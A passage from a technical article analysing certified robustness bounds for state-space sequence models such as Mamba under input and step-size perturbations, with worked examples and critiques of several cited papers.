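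Anand and Pappas tested this by training linear predictors on a noisy sine wave with different look-back lengths $\ell$ and horizons $h$. The error under attack rose with both, but this is weak evidence for exponential growth. In the runs that vary the look-back length, the encoder is stable, with a reported spectral radius between 0.87 and 0.93, and they do not report the radius of $A_d$. In the runs that vary the horizon, the radius of $F$ is between 0.998 and 1.003, too close to 1 for fast growth. Some increase would also occur in a stable model, because a longer look-back adds columns to $H$ and a longer horizon adds rows, and neither can lower the largest singular value of $H$.

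In their experiments on real data, an attack can have any norm as long as a detector does not flag it. They fine-tuned the model on such attacks to forecast hourly electricity consumption 12 hours ahead from the past 84 hours. They report up to 10 per cent less error per unit of attack norm than with ordinary adversarial training, which clips the attack's size (0.35 against 0.39). The total error was higher, 225 against 154, because the detector let through larger attacks.

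On a river-flow dataset, fine-tuning lowered the mean absolute error under attack from 12.06 to 10.10 and the error without an attack from 10.62 to 7.35. The attack therefore added 1.44 to the original model's error and 2.75 to the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate, but this comparison provides no evidence that it made the model less sensitive.

They also built an attack that needs no access to the model. It rescales the input window along its own direction, keeping the change just under the alarm threshold, and relies on the forecast scaling roughly in proportion to the input. This caused at least 33 per cent more error than projected gradient descent, a standard gradient attack, when the gradient attack used a small step size. On a dataset of daily births in the United States, the gradient attack raised the error only from 379.1 to 379.5, which on its own would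 make the forecaster seem almost immune, but rescaling raised it to 922.4.

A norm-based certificate covers attacks like these only if its radius is at least as large as the attacks. One of the sine-wave encoders had an unstable zero of magnitude 1.39, so an input change that grows by 39 per cent per step can push the hidden state further and further away while barely changing the encoder's output. A detector that monitors only the output would miss this attack, but the attack would eventually exceed any fixed limit on the input change.

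### A loose bound on changes of step size

So far, the step size has been the same in both runs. Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, considers an adversary who changes it, and bounds the effect on the spectral radius of the transition. For a fixed matrix $A$ and step sizes up to $\Delta_{\max}$, his Theorem 5 states that

$$\big|\rho(e^{\Delta_1A})-\rho(e^{\Delta_2A})\big|\le L_A\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|,\qquad L_A=\lVert A\rVert_2\,e^{\Delta_{\max}\lVert A\rVert_2}.$$

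For a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, Bonetto takes $\lVert A\rVert_2\approx1$ and $\Delta_{\max}\approx10$. The constant is then $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Moving the spectral radius by 0.01 therefore requires a change in step size of at least $0.01/22{,}000$, or $4.5\times10^{-7}$.

The inequality is valid, but it does not use the fact that Mamba's $A$ is diagonal with negative entries. For a decay rate of 1, the transition is $e^{-\Delta}$, and its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. By the mean value theorem, the step size must therefore change by at least 0.01 to change the transition by 0.01. This threshold is 22,000 times larger than the one from the inequality. It is nearly exact near $\Delta=0$, since going from $\Delta=0$ to $\Delta=0.01005$ lowers the transition by 0.01. It is still pessimistic at the other end of the range, since from $\Delta=10$ the step size would have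 to fall by 5.4 to raise the transition by 0.01.

The factor of 22,000 comes from bounding $\lVert e^{tA}\rVert$ by $e^{t\lVert A\rVert}$, which ignores the sign of $A$ and so is as large for a decaying model as for a growing one. If $(A+A^\top)/2$ has no positive eigenvalue, then $\lVert e^{tA}\rVert_2$ is at most 1 and $\lVert A\rVert_2$ alone is a valid constant.

Bonetto also argues that an attacker who wants to keep the spectral radius just above a detection threshold must control the step size to a precision of order $1/L_A$, so a larger $L_A$ provides "a natural barrier" against fine manipulation. This is backwards, because $L_A$ is only an upper bound on how steeply the spectral radius can change with the step size, and a larger bound guarantees less. Multiplying $L_A$ by a million leaves the theorem true and shrinks the guaranteed threshold to $4.5\times10^{-13}$, but it doesn't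 change the model or make it harder to attack.

Given the true slope, the attacker needs little precision in the step size. With a decay rate of 1, a spectral radius of 0.3 corresponds to a step size of about 1.2, where the slope has magnitude 0.3. An error of 0.01 in the step size then moves the spectral radius by only 0.003. If the slope were as steep as $L_A$ allows, a large shift in the spectral radius would require a smaller change in step size than it does with the true slope.

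## Selective models, where the input sets the step size

In a selective model, a perturbation can change both where the hidden state is heading and how far it moves in one step. Under a zero-order hold, one cell of the hidden state follows the weighted average from the first section:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1-a_t)\,c_t,\qquad a_t=e^{-\lambda\Delta_t},\qquad c_t=\frac{B_tu_t}{\lambda}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the cell's input and $B_t$ is its input coefficient, and both depend on the layer's input. We call the target $c_t$ the equilibrium and the factor $1-a_t$ the input weight. The input weight is the fraction of the distance to the equilibrium that the state covers in one step.

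As with fixed coefficients, the state stays between $-M$ and $M$ if it starts there and every equilibrium lies there, whatever the step sizes. A finite $M$ exists for every input because each Mamba block begins with layer normalisation, whose output is limited in size. With 64 coordinates and no learned scaling, for example, no normalised coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{63}$, about 7.9. Humphries and Midgley use interval arithmetic to propagate these limits through the block and take the largest possible $|B_tu_t|/\lambda$ as $M$.

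This invariant implies only that two runs are never more than $2M$ apart. A useful certificate also has to shrink when the perturbation does.

### Three contributions to the gap

Mark the perturbed run with primes and let $e_t=h_t-h_t'$. Subtract one update from the other, then add and subtract $a_th_{t-1}'$ and $(1-a_t)c_t'$:

$$e_t = \underbrace{a_t\,e_{t-1}}_{\text{carried gap}} + \underbrace{(1-a_t)(c_t-c_t')}_{\text{changed equilibrium}} + \underbrace{(a_t-a_t')(h_{t-1}'-c_t')}_{\text{changed transition}}.$$

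This is an exact identity. In the example from the first section, both runs start at 0 and move toward an equilibrium of 1, and the perturbation raises $\lambda\Delta_t$ from 0.1 to 0.2. The carried gap and the changed equilibrium contribute nothing, so the whole gap comes from the changed transition, which contributes $(0.905-0.819)\times(0-1)=-0.086$.

The gated recurrent unit has a similar identity, except that a gap in the hidden state also changes its gate. Mamba has no such feedback because its step size does not depend on the hidden state. The remaining risk is that the gap accumulates, since a perturbation that changes every input adds a new term from the changed transition at every step.

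### What frozen coefficients leave out

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, asked whether small errors from low-precision arithmetic build up in Mamba's hidden state. They computed the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run exponential rate at which a small gap grows per step. For one cell, the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$ is $a_t$, and the product of these derivatives over $T$ steps is

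$$a_1a_2\cdots a_T=e^{-\lambda(\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_T)}.$$

The exponent is therefore $-\lambda$ times the average step size, and it is never positive. They conclude that small changes to the state and the input cannot cause deviations that grow exponentially.

The calculation is correct, but it covers only the gap carried over from the previous step. Because it holds the coefficients at their nominal values, it implies that two runs with the same starting state and the same equilibria never separate. In the example above, the two runs separate by 0.086 in one step.

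The omission does not affect the conclusion about growth for a change at a single step, because the change creates one gap and every later transition shrinks it. But rounding errors and adversarial changes can occur at every step, and the exponent does not bound the sum of their effects. Nor does an exponent of zero guarantee that an existing gap fades. With $\lambda=1$ and step sizes of $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \ldots$, the step sizes add up to 1, so the gap never falls below 37 per cent of its initial size.

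Halloran and colleagues also compared models in full and 16-bit precision on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The accuracy of pretrained Mamba models changed by an average of 0.10 percentage points with one 16-bit format and 0.48 with the other. For Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text, the changes were 0.13 and 0.41. These results suggest that rounding does little harm in practice, but test accuracy can stay the same while the hidden states move, and rounding errors are not chosen to cause the largest possible change.

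### Adding up changes of step size

*A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the perturbation change the step size. Cao and colleagues treat the selective scan as one fixed continuous-time system sampled at irregular times. They prove that its state stays bounded, then give a two-term bound on the effect of a perturbation, which grows linearly with sequence length. According to Humphries and Midgley, the theorem covers one layer without normalisation, for inputs in a known bounded set.

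For a single cell, a bound of this kind follows directly from the error identity. Suppose the equilibria of the two runs differ by at most $\eta$ and their step sizes by at most $\eta_\Delta$. The slope of $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$ never exceeds $\lambda$ in magnitude, so the transitions differ by at most $\lambda\eta_\Delta$. The perturbed state is at most $2M$ from its equilibrium, so the changed transition contributes at most $2M\lambda\eta_\Delta$ per step. For two runs from the same state, the total after $L$ steps is

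$$|e_L|\le\eta+2M\lambda\,\eta_\Delta\,L.$$

As with fixed coefficients, the equilibrium term does not grow with $L$, because each of its contributions is multiplied by the input weight $1-a_t$. The term for the changed transition has no such factor. When steps are short, the influence of earlier states decays slowly, but the bound still adds the full $2M\lambda\eta_\Delta$ for each step. At $\lambda\Delta=0.0001$, increasing $\lambda\Delta$ by 0.01 changes the transition by 99.5 times the input weight.

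A positive lower bound $\Delta_{\text{lo}}$ on both runs' step sizes, called a floor, stops the growth. Each step then shrinks old contributions by at least the factor $e^{-\lambda\Delta_{\text{lo}}}$, and the geometric sum gives

$$|e_L|\le\eta+\frac{2M\lambda\,\eta_\Delta}{e^{\lambda\Delta_{\text{lo}}}-1}\le\eta+\frac{2M\,\eta_\Delta}{\Delta_{\text{lo}}}$$

at every length. Cao and colleagues have a slightly larger version of this cap. It is of order $1/\Delta_{\text{lo}}$, so halving the floor roughly doubles it.

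No proof can remove the growth if we know only that the step sizes differ by at most $\eta_\Delta$. Suppose the equilibrium alternates between 1 and $-1$ in both runs, with $\lambda=1$. When it is 1, the perturbed run takes a step of 0.001 and the nominal run takes a step of nearly zero. When it is $-1$, the step sizes swap. They never differ by more than 0.001, yet the perturbed run drifts towards 1 and the nominal run towards $-1$. The runs are 0.79 apart after 1,000 steps and 1.99 apart after 10,000. Making $\eta_\Delta$ smaller only delays this. A certificate for every length therefore needs more information about the step sizes, such as a floor.

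### How small a floor can be

Mamba computes its step size as $\Delta=\text{softplus}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, where the pre-activation $z$ is a linear function of quantities computed from the layer's input. This is always positive, but for negative $z$ it is close to $e^z$:

| Lowest possible $z$ | Floor | Cap on the step-size term for $M=1$, $\eta_\Delta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 0.13 | 0.016 |
| $-5$ | 0.0067 | 0.30 |
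| $-10$ | 0.000045 | 44 |
| $-48$ | $1.4\times10^{-21}$ | $1.4\times10^{18}$ |

Two states between $-1$ and 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the last two caps are useless. In a Mamba model that Humphries and Midgley trained on order book data, the smallest floor they could prove was about $1.3\times10^{-21}$. The smallest step the model can take may be much larger, since interval arithmetic combines worst cases that need not occur together, but a data-free certificate can use only a proved floor.

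Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, also rely on a floor. They train a selective model to predict the next output of an unknown dynamical system and bound how much a change in the system's noise at one time $\tau$ can affect the expected prediction loss at a later time $t$. Their bound is proportional to

$$(t-\tau)^5\,\max(\alpha,r)^{\,t-\tau},$$

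where $r<1$ is the rate at which the system itself forgets. The number $\alpha$ is the largest transition possible at the floor, which they obtain as $\text{softplus}(p-\lVert q\rVert\bar y)$ from the weights $p$ and $q$ of the step-size layer and a limit $\bar y$ on the inputs.

The bound eventually decays because the noise changes only once. If the slowest cell has $\lambda=1$ and the lowest pre-activation is $-5$, then $\alpha$ is about 0.9933. For a system that forgets faster than this, the expression above grows for about 745 steps and peaks at about $1.5\times10^{12}$ before it falls. With a lowest pre-activation of $-10$, the peak comes after about 110,000 steps. This growth matters little to Tang and colleagues, who need a decaying bound to prove that training generalises to new systems, but it would make the bound a poor certificate for a particular prediction.

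### Measuring the change as a ratio

Humphries and Midgley limit the ratio between the step sizes instead of their difference. Their condition is

$$|\log\Delta_t-\log\Delta_t'|\le\rho$$

at every step, so neither step size is more than $e^\rho$ times the other. For $\rho=0.01$, they differ by about 1 per cent. The example in which two runs drift apart violates this condition, because a step of 0.001 is many times larger than a step of nearly zero.

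**The ratio lemma.** Lengthening a step by 1 per cent raises its input weight by at most 1 per cent. Let $x=\lambda\Delta_t$ for the original step and $x'=\lambda\Delta_t'$ for the longer one, and write the input weight as $w(x)=1-e^{-x}$. This curve starts at zero and flattens as $x$ grows, so the ratio $w(x)/x$ falls. Since $x'>x$, it follows that $w(x')/x'\le w(x)/x$, and therefore $w(x')/w(x)\le x'/x$.

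- If $x'\ge x$, then $w(x')/x'\le w(x)/x$. Multiplying by $x'$, which is at most $e^\rho x$, gives $w(x')\le e^\rho w(x)$. The input weight therefore rises by at most $(e^\rho-1)\,w(x)$.
- If $x'<x$, the same comparison gives $w(x')\ge e^{-\rho}w(x)$. The input weight falls by at most $(1-e^{-\rho})\,w(x)$, which is no larger than $(e^\rho-1)\,w(x)$.

The transition is one minus the input weight, so it changes by the same amount, and in both cases

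$$|a_t-a_t'|\le(e^\rho-1)(1-a_t).$$

When $\lambda\Delta$ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example, the lemma bounds the change in the transition by 0.095, and the actual change is 0.086. This bound now contains the factor $1-a_t$, which was missing from the additive argument.

**The convex recursion.** Suppose the equilibria of the two runs differ by at most $\eta$, and the perturbed run's equilibria and starting state lie between $-M$ and $M$. By the invariant, its later states do too, so $|h_{t-1}'-c_t'|\le2M$. Taking absolute values in the error identity gives

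$$|e_t|\le a_t|e_{t-1}|+(1-a_t)\,\eta+(1-a_t)\,2M(e^\rho-1).$$

Collect the last two terms by setting $E=\eta+2M(e^\rho-1)$:

$$|e_t|\le a_t|e_{t-1}|+(1-a_t)\,E.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old gap and $E$. If the old gap is at most $E$, so is the new one. Two runs that start from the same state have a gap of zero, so by induction

$$|h_t-h_t'|\le\eta+2M(e^\rho-1)$$

at every length, with no floor. A very short step adds almost nothing to the gap and shrinks it almost not at all, and the two effects stay in proportion however short the step is.

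With $M=1$, $\eta=0$ and $\rho=0.01$, the bound is $2\times(e^{0.01}-1)$, about 0.0201. So if the perturbation changes every step size by up to about 1 per cent and does not change the equilibria, the hidden state moves by at most about 1 per cent of the distance between its extreme values.

For runs that start apart, let $P_t=a_1a_2\cdots a_t$. Unrolling the recursion gives

$$|e_t|\le P_t\,|e_0|+(1-P_t)\,E.$$

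If the initial gap is 0.5 and the values of $\lambda\Delta_t$ sum to 3, then $P_t$ is about 0.05 and the bound is 0.044. Without a floor, $P_t$ need not approach zero, so the only bound guaranteed for every sequence length is the larger of $|e_0|$ and $E$.

The proof treats one step at a time, so $\eta$ and $\rho$ may also vary between steps. $E$ is then the largest value of $\eta_t+2M(e^{\rho_t}-1)$ over all steps. This is smaller than the value computed from the largest $\eta$ and the largest $\rho$ when the two occur at different steps.

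The result also has a continuous-time proof close to that of Cao and colleagues. According to Humphries and Midgley, Cao and colleagues state that the two runs' inputs cannot be compared directly because they switch at different times. Humphries and Midgley stretch or shrink each step of the perturbed run to the length of the matching nominal step. The switching times then coincide, and the existing argument gives the same constant.

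### Where the value of ρ comes from

The theorem is useful only if we can prove a small $\rho$ for the model. For softplus, the slope of $\log\Delta$ with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{d\log\Delta}{dz}=\frac{\text{sigmoid}(z)}{\text{softplus}(z)},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. If the perturbation moves $z$ by at most $\zeta$, then $\rho=\zeta$ is valid, however negative $z$ is. To raise the step size from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-3}$, the perturbation would have to move $z$ by nearly 14.

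Humphries and Midgley also trained a model whose step size stays in a fixed range:

$$\Delta=\Delta_{\min}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{\Delta_{\min}}\right)^{\text{sigmoid}(z)}.$$

The slope of $\log\Delta$ is then at most $\tfrac14\log(\Delta_{\max}/\Delta_{\min})$. For a range from 0.001 to 0.1, that is 1.15.

The theorem helps little if we know only a floor $\Delta_{\text{lo}}$ on the step size and an additive limit $\eta_\Delta$ on its change. The best ratio we can derive from them is $e^\rho=1+\eta_\Delta/\Delta_{\text{lo}}$, which makes the step-size term $2M\eta_\Delta/\Delta_{\text{lo}}$, the same cap as before. The result improves when we bound $\log\Delta$ directly through $z$.

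Two runs that start from the same state and whose equilibria differ by at most $\eta$ can never be more than $2M+\eta$ apart. $E$ exceeds this trivial limit once $\rho$ is above $\log 2$, about 0.69, so the theorem helps only when the perturbation changes every step size by less than a factor of two.

### The alternating construction

To test how much the bound could improve, Humphries and Midgley construct two runs that end up far apart. In the simplest case, $\eta=0$, both runs have the same equilibrium, which alternates between $M$ and $-M$. Let $Q=e^\rho$ and let $s$ be a small positive number.

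| Equilibrium | $\lambda\Delta$, nominal run | $\lambda\Delta$, perturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | $Qs$ | $s$ |
| $-M$ | $s$ | $Qs$ |

The nominal run always takes the longer step towards $M$, and the perturbed run towards $-M$. Each run settles near the average of $M$ and $-M$ weighted by step length, which is $M(Q-1)/(Q+1)$ for the nominal run and $-M(Q-1)/(Q+1)$ for the perturbed run.

The error identity shows how the gap gets there. The factor $a_t-a_t'$ changes sign from one step to the next, but so does $h_{t-1}'-c_t'$, so the changed transition always widens the gap. Over two steps it adds about $2M(Q-1)s$. The transitions meanwhile remove the fraction $(Q+1)s$ of the existing gap. The gap stops growing when the two amounts are equal, which happens at

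$$2M\,\frac{Q-1}{Q+1}=2M\tanh(\rho/2).$$

With $M=1$ and $\rho=0.01$, the nominal run stays near 0.005 and the perturbed run near $-0.005$, so the gap is about 0.0100. At $s=0.01$, the gap takes about 300 steps to come within 5 per cent of this value. If the equilibria also differ by $\eta$ throughout, the gap approaches $\eta+2M\tanh(\rho/2)$.

Any bound that depends only on $M$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ has to cover these runs, so it cannot be lower than that. The step-size term of the theorem is $e^\rho+1$ times the constructed one, because

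$$\frac{2M(e^\rho-1)}{2M\tanh(\rho/2)}=e^\rho+1.$$

At $\rho=0.01$ this factor is 2.01, and at $\rho=0.6$ it is 2.82. If the equilibria also differ, the full bound is closer to the constructed gap. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.01$, the bound is 0.120 and the gap is about 0.110.

For small $\rho$, the factor of 2 comes from one inequality in the proof, where the recursion uses a distance of $2M$ between the perturbed state and its equilibrium at every step. In the construction, the state stays near zero, about $M$ from the equilibrium. A state can be $2M$ from its equilibrium for a while, if it is at $-M$ when the equilibrium jumps to $M$, but it then moves towards $M$ and the distance shrinks.

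For $\eta>0$, the construction needs the nominal equilibrium to reach $M+\eta$, but in a real model the same limit $M$ applies to both runs' equilibria. Keeping the construction within that limit gives gaps that approach $\eta+(2M-\eta)\tanh(\rho/2)$, or 0.1095 instead of 0.110 in the last example. Nobody has proved what the largest gap is in either case.

### A search for larger gaps

Humphries and Midgley also searched numerically for worse runs. They took one cell with $\lambda=1$ and $M=1$, started both runs at 0 and used gradient ascent to adjust the step sizes and equilibria. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 loses no generality, because the recursion depends on $\lambda$ and $\Delta$ only through their product. The search started from 64 random sequences and from sequences shaped like the construction. It covered five values of $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.6, two values of $\eta$ and lengths from 10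 to 1,000 steps, with $\lambda\Delta$ free to range from 0.0001 to 10.

The search found no gap larger than $\eta+2M\tanh(\rho/2)$. From 300 steps on, it came within 0.01 per cent of this value when it started near the construction and within 0.4 per cent when it started from random sequences. The random starts are the better evidence because they reached nearly the same value without using the construction. The constructed value is therefore probably the true worst case, which would make the theorem's bound too large by a factor of $e^\rho+1$ when $\eta=0$, although a search cannot prove this.

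In a second search, with $\eta=0$, they restricted the step sizes to values that a model could produce from its pre-activation. One version used the bounded step size from 0.001 to 0.1, with $z$ between $-8$ and 8. The other used softplus with $z$ between $-48$ and 2. In both, they chose the allowed change in $z$ so that $\rho=0.01$. The largest gap grew with sequence length and again levelled off at about 0.01, half the theorem's bound.

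This setting allows a direct comparison with the additive bound. Putting the same limits into its formula gives the values below.

| Steps | Theorem | Additive, bounded step size, no floor | Additive, bounded step size, with floor | Additive, softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0201 | 0.0052 | 0.0051 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.0201 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0201 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 18 |
| 3,000 | 0.0201 | 1.5 | 0.49 | 53 |
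| limit | 0.0201 | none | 0.51 | about $10^{19}$ |

With the bounded step size, the additive bound is the smaller of the two for short sequences and the larger from step 39 onward, or from step 40 with the floor. This crossover comes earlier as $\lambda$ grows, roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. It is at step 3 for $\lambda=17.14$, the fastest decay rate in the trained model with a bounded step size.

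With softplus, the additive bound is the larger of the two bounds from step 2 onward. From step 114 it also exceeds 2, the trivial limit on the gap. The floor of about $1.4\times10^{-21}$ makes no visible difference at these lengths, because the geometric sum would take on the order of $10^{20}$ steps to level off.

The theorem's advantage over a bound with a floor depends heavily on the range of step sizes. When $z$ can pass through zero, as here, and the largest step size is 100 times the smallest, the floored additive term is at most 25.8 times the theorem's. That number follows from the range alone. If the model kept $z$ between 3 and 4, its step sizes would vary much less, and the floored additive bound would be smaller than the theorem's.

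Using each cell's exact floor could also make the additive bound the smaller one in some cells. In the trained model with a bounded step size, Humphries and Midgley replaced each proven floor with the smallest step size that an attack could reach, which is never below the true floor. The ratio of the additive term to theirs then ranged from 0.16 to 25 across cells, and in about a tenth of the cells an exact floor could make the additive term smaller than theirs. Each bound is valid under its own conditions, so a certificate can compute both for each cell and keep the smaller.

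### The update in the released code

The theorem assumes a zero-order hold, but Mamba's released code uses $\Delta_tB_tu_t$ as its input term. We can still write the update as a weighted average if we enlarge the equilibrium:

$$h_t=a_th_{t-1}+(1-a_t)\,\Psi(\lambda\Delta_t)\,b_t,\qquad \Psi(x)=\frac{x}{1-e^{-x}},\qquad b_t=\frac{B_tu_t}{\lambda}.$$

The factor $\Psi$ is close to 1 for short steps and close to $x$ for long ones. As with fixed coefficients, the certificate therefore needs an upper bound $\Delta_{\text{hi}}$ on the step size but no lower bound.

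The step size now also affects the equilibrium. When $\Delta$ changes by the factor $e^\rho$, $\Psi$ changes by no more than that factor, which adds one more term of size $M(e^\rho-1)$. Let $M$ bound $|b_t'|$, let $\eta_b$ bound the change of $b_t$, and let $G=\Psi(\lambda\Delta_{\text{hi}})$. For two runs that start at zero, Humphries and Midgley obtain

$$|h_t-h_t'|\le G\,\eta_b+3GM(e^\rho-1).$$

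With $\lambda=1$, $M=1$, $\eta_b=0$ and $\rho=0.01$, a ceiling of 0.1 gives 0.032, and a ceiling of 10 gives 0.30.

The extra term is much too large for short steps, since $\Psi$ then hardly depends on the step size. The slope of $\log\Psi$ with respect to $\log x$ is $1-x/(e^x-1)$, which increases with $x$. Let $\kappa$ be its value at $\lambda\Delta_{\text{hi}}$. Replacing $3(e^\rho-1)$ with $2(e^\rho-1)+(e^{\kappa\rho}-1)$ keeps the bound valid. At a ceiling of 0.1, $\kappa$ is 0.049 and the bound falls from 0.032 to 0.022, close to the zero-order-hold value of 0.0201.

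A ceiling on the step size is a much milder requirement than a floor. Layer normalisation limits $z$ in both directions, but if $z$ lies between $-48$ and 48, softplus gives a floor of about $10^{-21}$ and a ceiling of 48. A bound that divides by the floor is useless, while one that grows in proportion to the ceiling is only about 48 times larger at $\lambda=1$.

### Models outside the theorem

The proof needs a diagonal matrix $A$, so that the state splits into separate cells, and a real transition between 0 and 1 in each cell. The complex-valued transitions of Mamba-3 do not meet the second condition. A complex transition rotates the state as it shrinks it, so the new state is no longer a weighted average of the old state and the equilibrium. For example, a transition $a$ with $|a|=0.99$ that rotates the state by 0.1 radians has $|1-a|=0.10$. The magnitudes of the two weights add up to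 1.09 instead of 1, so the proof no longer establishes the invariant or the recursion for the gap. Humphries and Midgley leave an extension to such models for future work.

Their paper is a preprint. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check the weighted-average form, the invariant and part of the argument about layer normalisation, but not the ratio lemma, the main theorem or the lower bound. They disclose that Claude, a language model, helped draft and check the proofs. The main theorem is short enough to verify by hand from the steps above. The value of $M$ for a trained model is harder to check, because it comes from Python code that they tested but did not formally verify.

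## From the hidden state to a block output and a decision

The theorem for one cell bounds the state gap using three numbers: a limit $M$ on the size of the equilibria, a limit $\eta$ on how far they move, and a limit $\rho$ on the change in $\log\Delta$. In a Mamba block, all three depend on the layers before the scan, and a user cares about the output of the layers after it. Humphries and Midgley therefore follow a perturbation through the whole block.

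The block normalises its input and projects it into two branches. The scan branch applies a short convolution over time and the SiLU function, $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x)$, to produce the scan input $u$. Linear maps of $u$ give $B$, $C$ and the pre-activation $z$ of the step size. The scan updates the hidden state, and the readout is $y=\sum_n C_nh_n+Du$, where $D$ is a fixed weight. The other branch, the gate, passes through its own SiLU and multiplies the readout. An output projection returns the result to the model's width, and a residual connection adds the block's original input.

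If no coordinate of the input moves by more than $\delta$, each output coordinate of a linear map moves by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights in its row. When two linear maps follow each other, as on the way to $z$, multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values can give a tighter bound, because terms with opposite signs can cancel. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a Lipschitz constant of about 1.1 for SiLU. Using 1, the constant for tanh, would make the certificate invalid.

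### Products need bounded factors

The block multiplies activations in three places: $B$ by $u$, $C$ by $h$, and the readout by the gate. The change in a product splits into two parts:

$$Bu-B'u'=B\,(u-u')+u'\,(B-B').$$

If $|B|\le\hat B$ and $|u'|\le\hat u$, the product $Bu$ changes by at most $\hat B$ times the change in $u$ plus $\hat u$ times the change in $B$. This bound requires limits on the factors as well as on their changes. Raising both factors by 0.01 increases the product by 0.0201 if they start at 1, but by about 20 if they start at 1,000.

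Without normalisation, a Mamba block would have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. For large positive values, SiLU is close to the identity, so $B$, $C$, $u$ and the gate can all grow in proportion to the input. The output contains their product, so it can grow like the fourth power of the input's size.

Layer normalisation prevents this. Before the learned gain $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$, its output is a vector $r$ whose $d$ coordinates sum to zero and whose Euclidean norm is at most $\sqrt d$. The earlier limit of $\sqrt{d-1}$ on each coordinate follows from this, but using it alone wastes information. Let $v$ be a row of the input projection multiplied by the gain, and $\bar v$ the mean of its entries. Subtracting $\bar v$ from every entry does not change $v^\top r$, because $r$ sums to zero, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

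$$|v^\top r|\le\sqrt d\,\lVert v-\bar v\mathbf 1\rVert_2.$$

For 64 entries that alternate between 0.1 and $-0.1$, this limit is 6.4, while the coordinate-by-coordinate limit is 50.8. If all 64 entries equal 0.1, the product is always zero, but the coordinate-by-coordinate limit is still 50.8. Humphries and Midgley use the tighter limit for the input projection and then use interval arithmetic for the steps after it.

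SiLU falls to about $-0.278$ at an input near $-1.28$ and then rises, so evaluating it only at the ends of the interval from $-2$ to 1 would give a lower limit of $-0.238$, which is too high.

### A two-channel block with numbers

Take a block of width 2 with gain 1 and offset 0. The normalised input is then always $(r,-r)$ with $r$ between $-1$ and 1. The input projection copies each coordinate into one channel of the scan branch and one of the gate branch, and the convolution averages the current and previous values. Let

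$$B=\frac{u_1+u_2}{2},\qquad C=\frac{u_1-u_2}{2},\qquad z_i=u_i-3,\qquad \Delta_i=\text{softplus}(z_i).$$

The two channels have one cell each, with decay rates 1 and 2, and both use a zero-order hold. The readout is $y_i=Ch_i+u_i$, and the output is the sum of the two gated channels.

The convolution's outputs lie between $-1$ and 1, so $u$ and $B$ lie between $-0.269$ and 0.731, and $C$ lies between $-0.5$ and 0.5. So $|Bu|$ is at most 0.534, which gives $M=0.534$ for the first cell and 0.267 for the second. In absolute value, the readouts are at most 0.998 and 0.865, and the activated gates are at most 0.731.

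Now let each normalised coordinate move by up to $\delta=0.01$ at every step. Hats mark the largest absolute values just listed.

| Stage | Limit on the change | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input projection | absolute row sum (1) times $\delta$ | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Convolution | times the absolute sum of the kernel (1) | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| SiLU, giving $u$ | times its largest slope on the interval (0.928) | 0.0093 | 0.0093 |
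| $B$, $C$ and $z$ | absolute weights times the changes in $u$ | 0.0093 | 0.0093 |
| $\log\Delta$, giving $\rho$ | times the slope of log-softplus (at most 1) | 0.0093 | 0.0093 |
| Equilibrium, giving $\eta$ | ($\hat B$ · change in $u$ + $\hat u$ · change in $B$) / $\lambda$ | 0.0136 | 0.0068 |
| Hidden state | $\eta+2M(e^\rho-1)$ | 0.0235 | 0.0118 |
| Readout | $\hat C$ · state gap + $M$ · change in $C$ + change in $u$ | 0.0260 | 0.0176 |
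| Gate | $\hat y$ · change in gate + largest gate · change in readout | 0.0283 | 0.0209 |
| Output projection | absolute weights times the two changes | 0.0492 | (both channels) |

The output therefore moves by at most 0.0492, or 4.92 times the input change, at every sequence length. If $r$ is held at 0.99 in one run and 0.98 in the other until the states settle, the outputs differ by 0.0169, so the bound is at most 2.9 times too large. Some of the excess comes from treating the channels as independent. The second coordinate is always the negative of the first, so $C$ is exactly half the convolution's first output and moves by at most 0.005, while the table's bound is 0.0093.

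In a real block, the same rules sum over many more terms, each with its worst-case sign. The blocks that Humphries and Midgley trained have width 64, 128 channels and 16 cells per channel, and their bounds range from 6.1 to 18.5 million times the input change. These figures apply when both runs' normalised inputs are outputs of the normalisation. If an attack shifts the normalised vector directly, the result may not be a possible output of the normalisation, so the intervals must be wider by $\delta$. At $\delta=0.01$, this raised the bounds by less than 5.2 per cent.

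### The same steps in predictive control

*Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar, 2026) uses Mamba to predict how a physical system will respond to a controller. An existing theorem guarantees that the controlled system is stable if the predictor is Lipschitz and certain other conditions hold. The paper outlines how to prove, stage by stage, that the predictor is Lipschitz, but computes no constants.

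Their outline has the same order. SiLU and softplus have finite constants everywhere. The exponential that forms the transition has constant $e^b$ on an interval with upper end $b$. Its argument here, $-\lambda\Delta$, is never positive, so the constant is at most 1. For the gate, they prove the product rule and note that it requires bounded factors. They don't specify where the bounds come from, but the normalisation before their Mamba block can supply them. It divides each vector by its root mean square, so no coordinate exceeds $\sqrt d$ times its learned weight.

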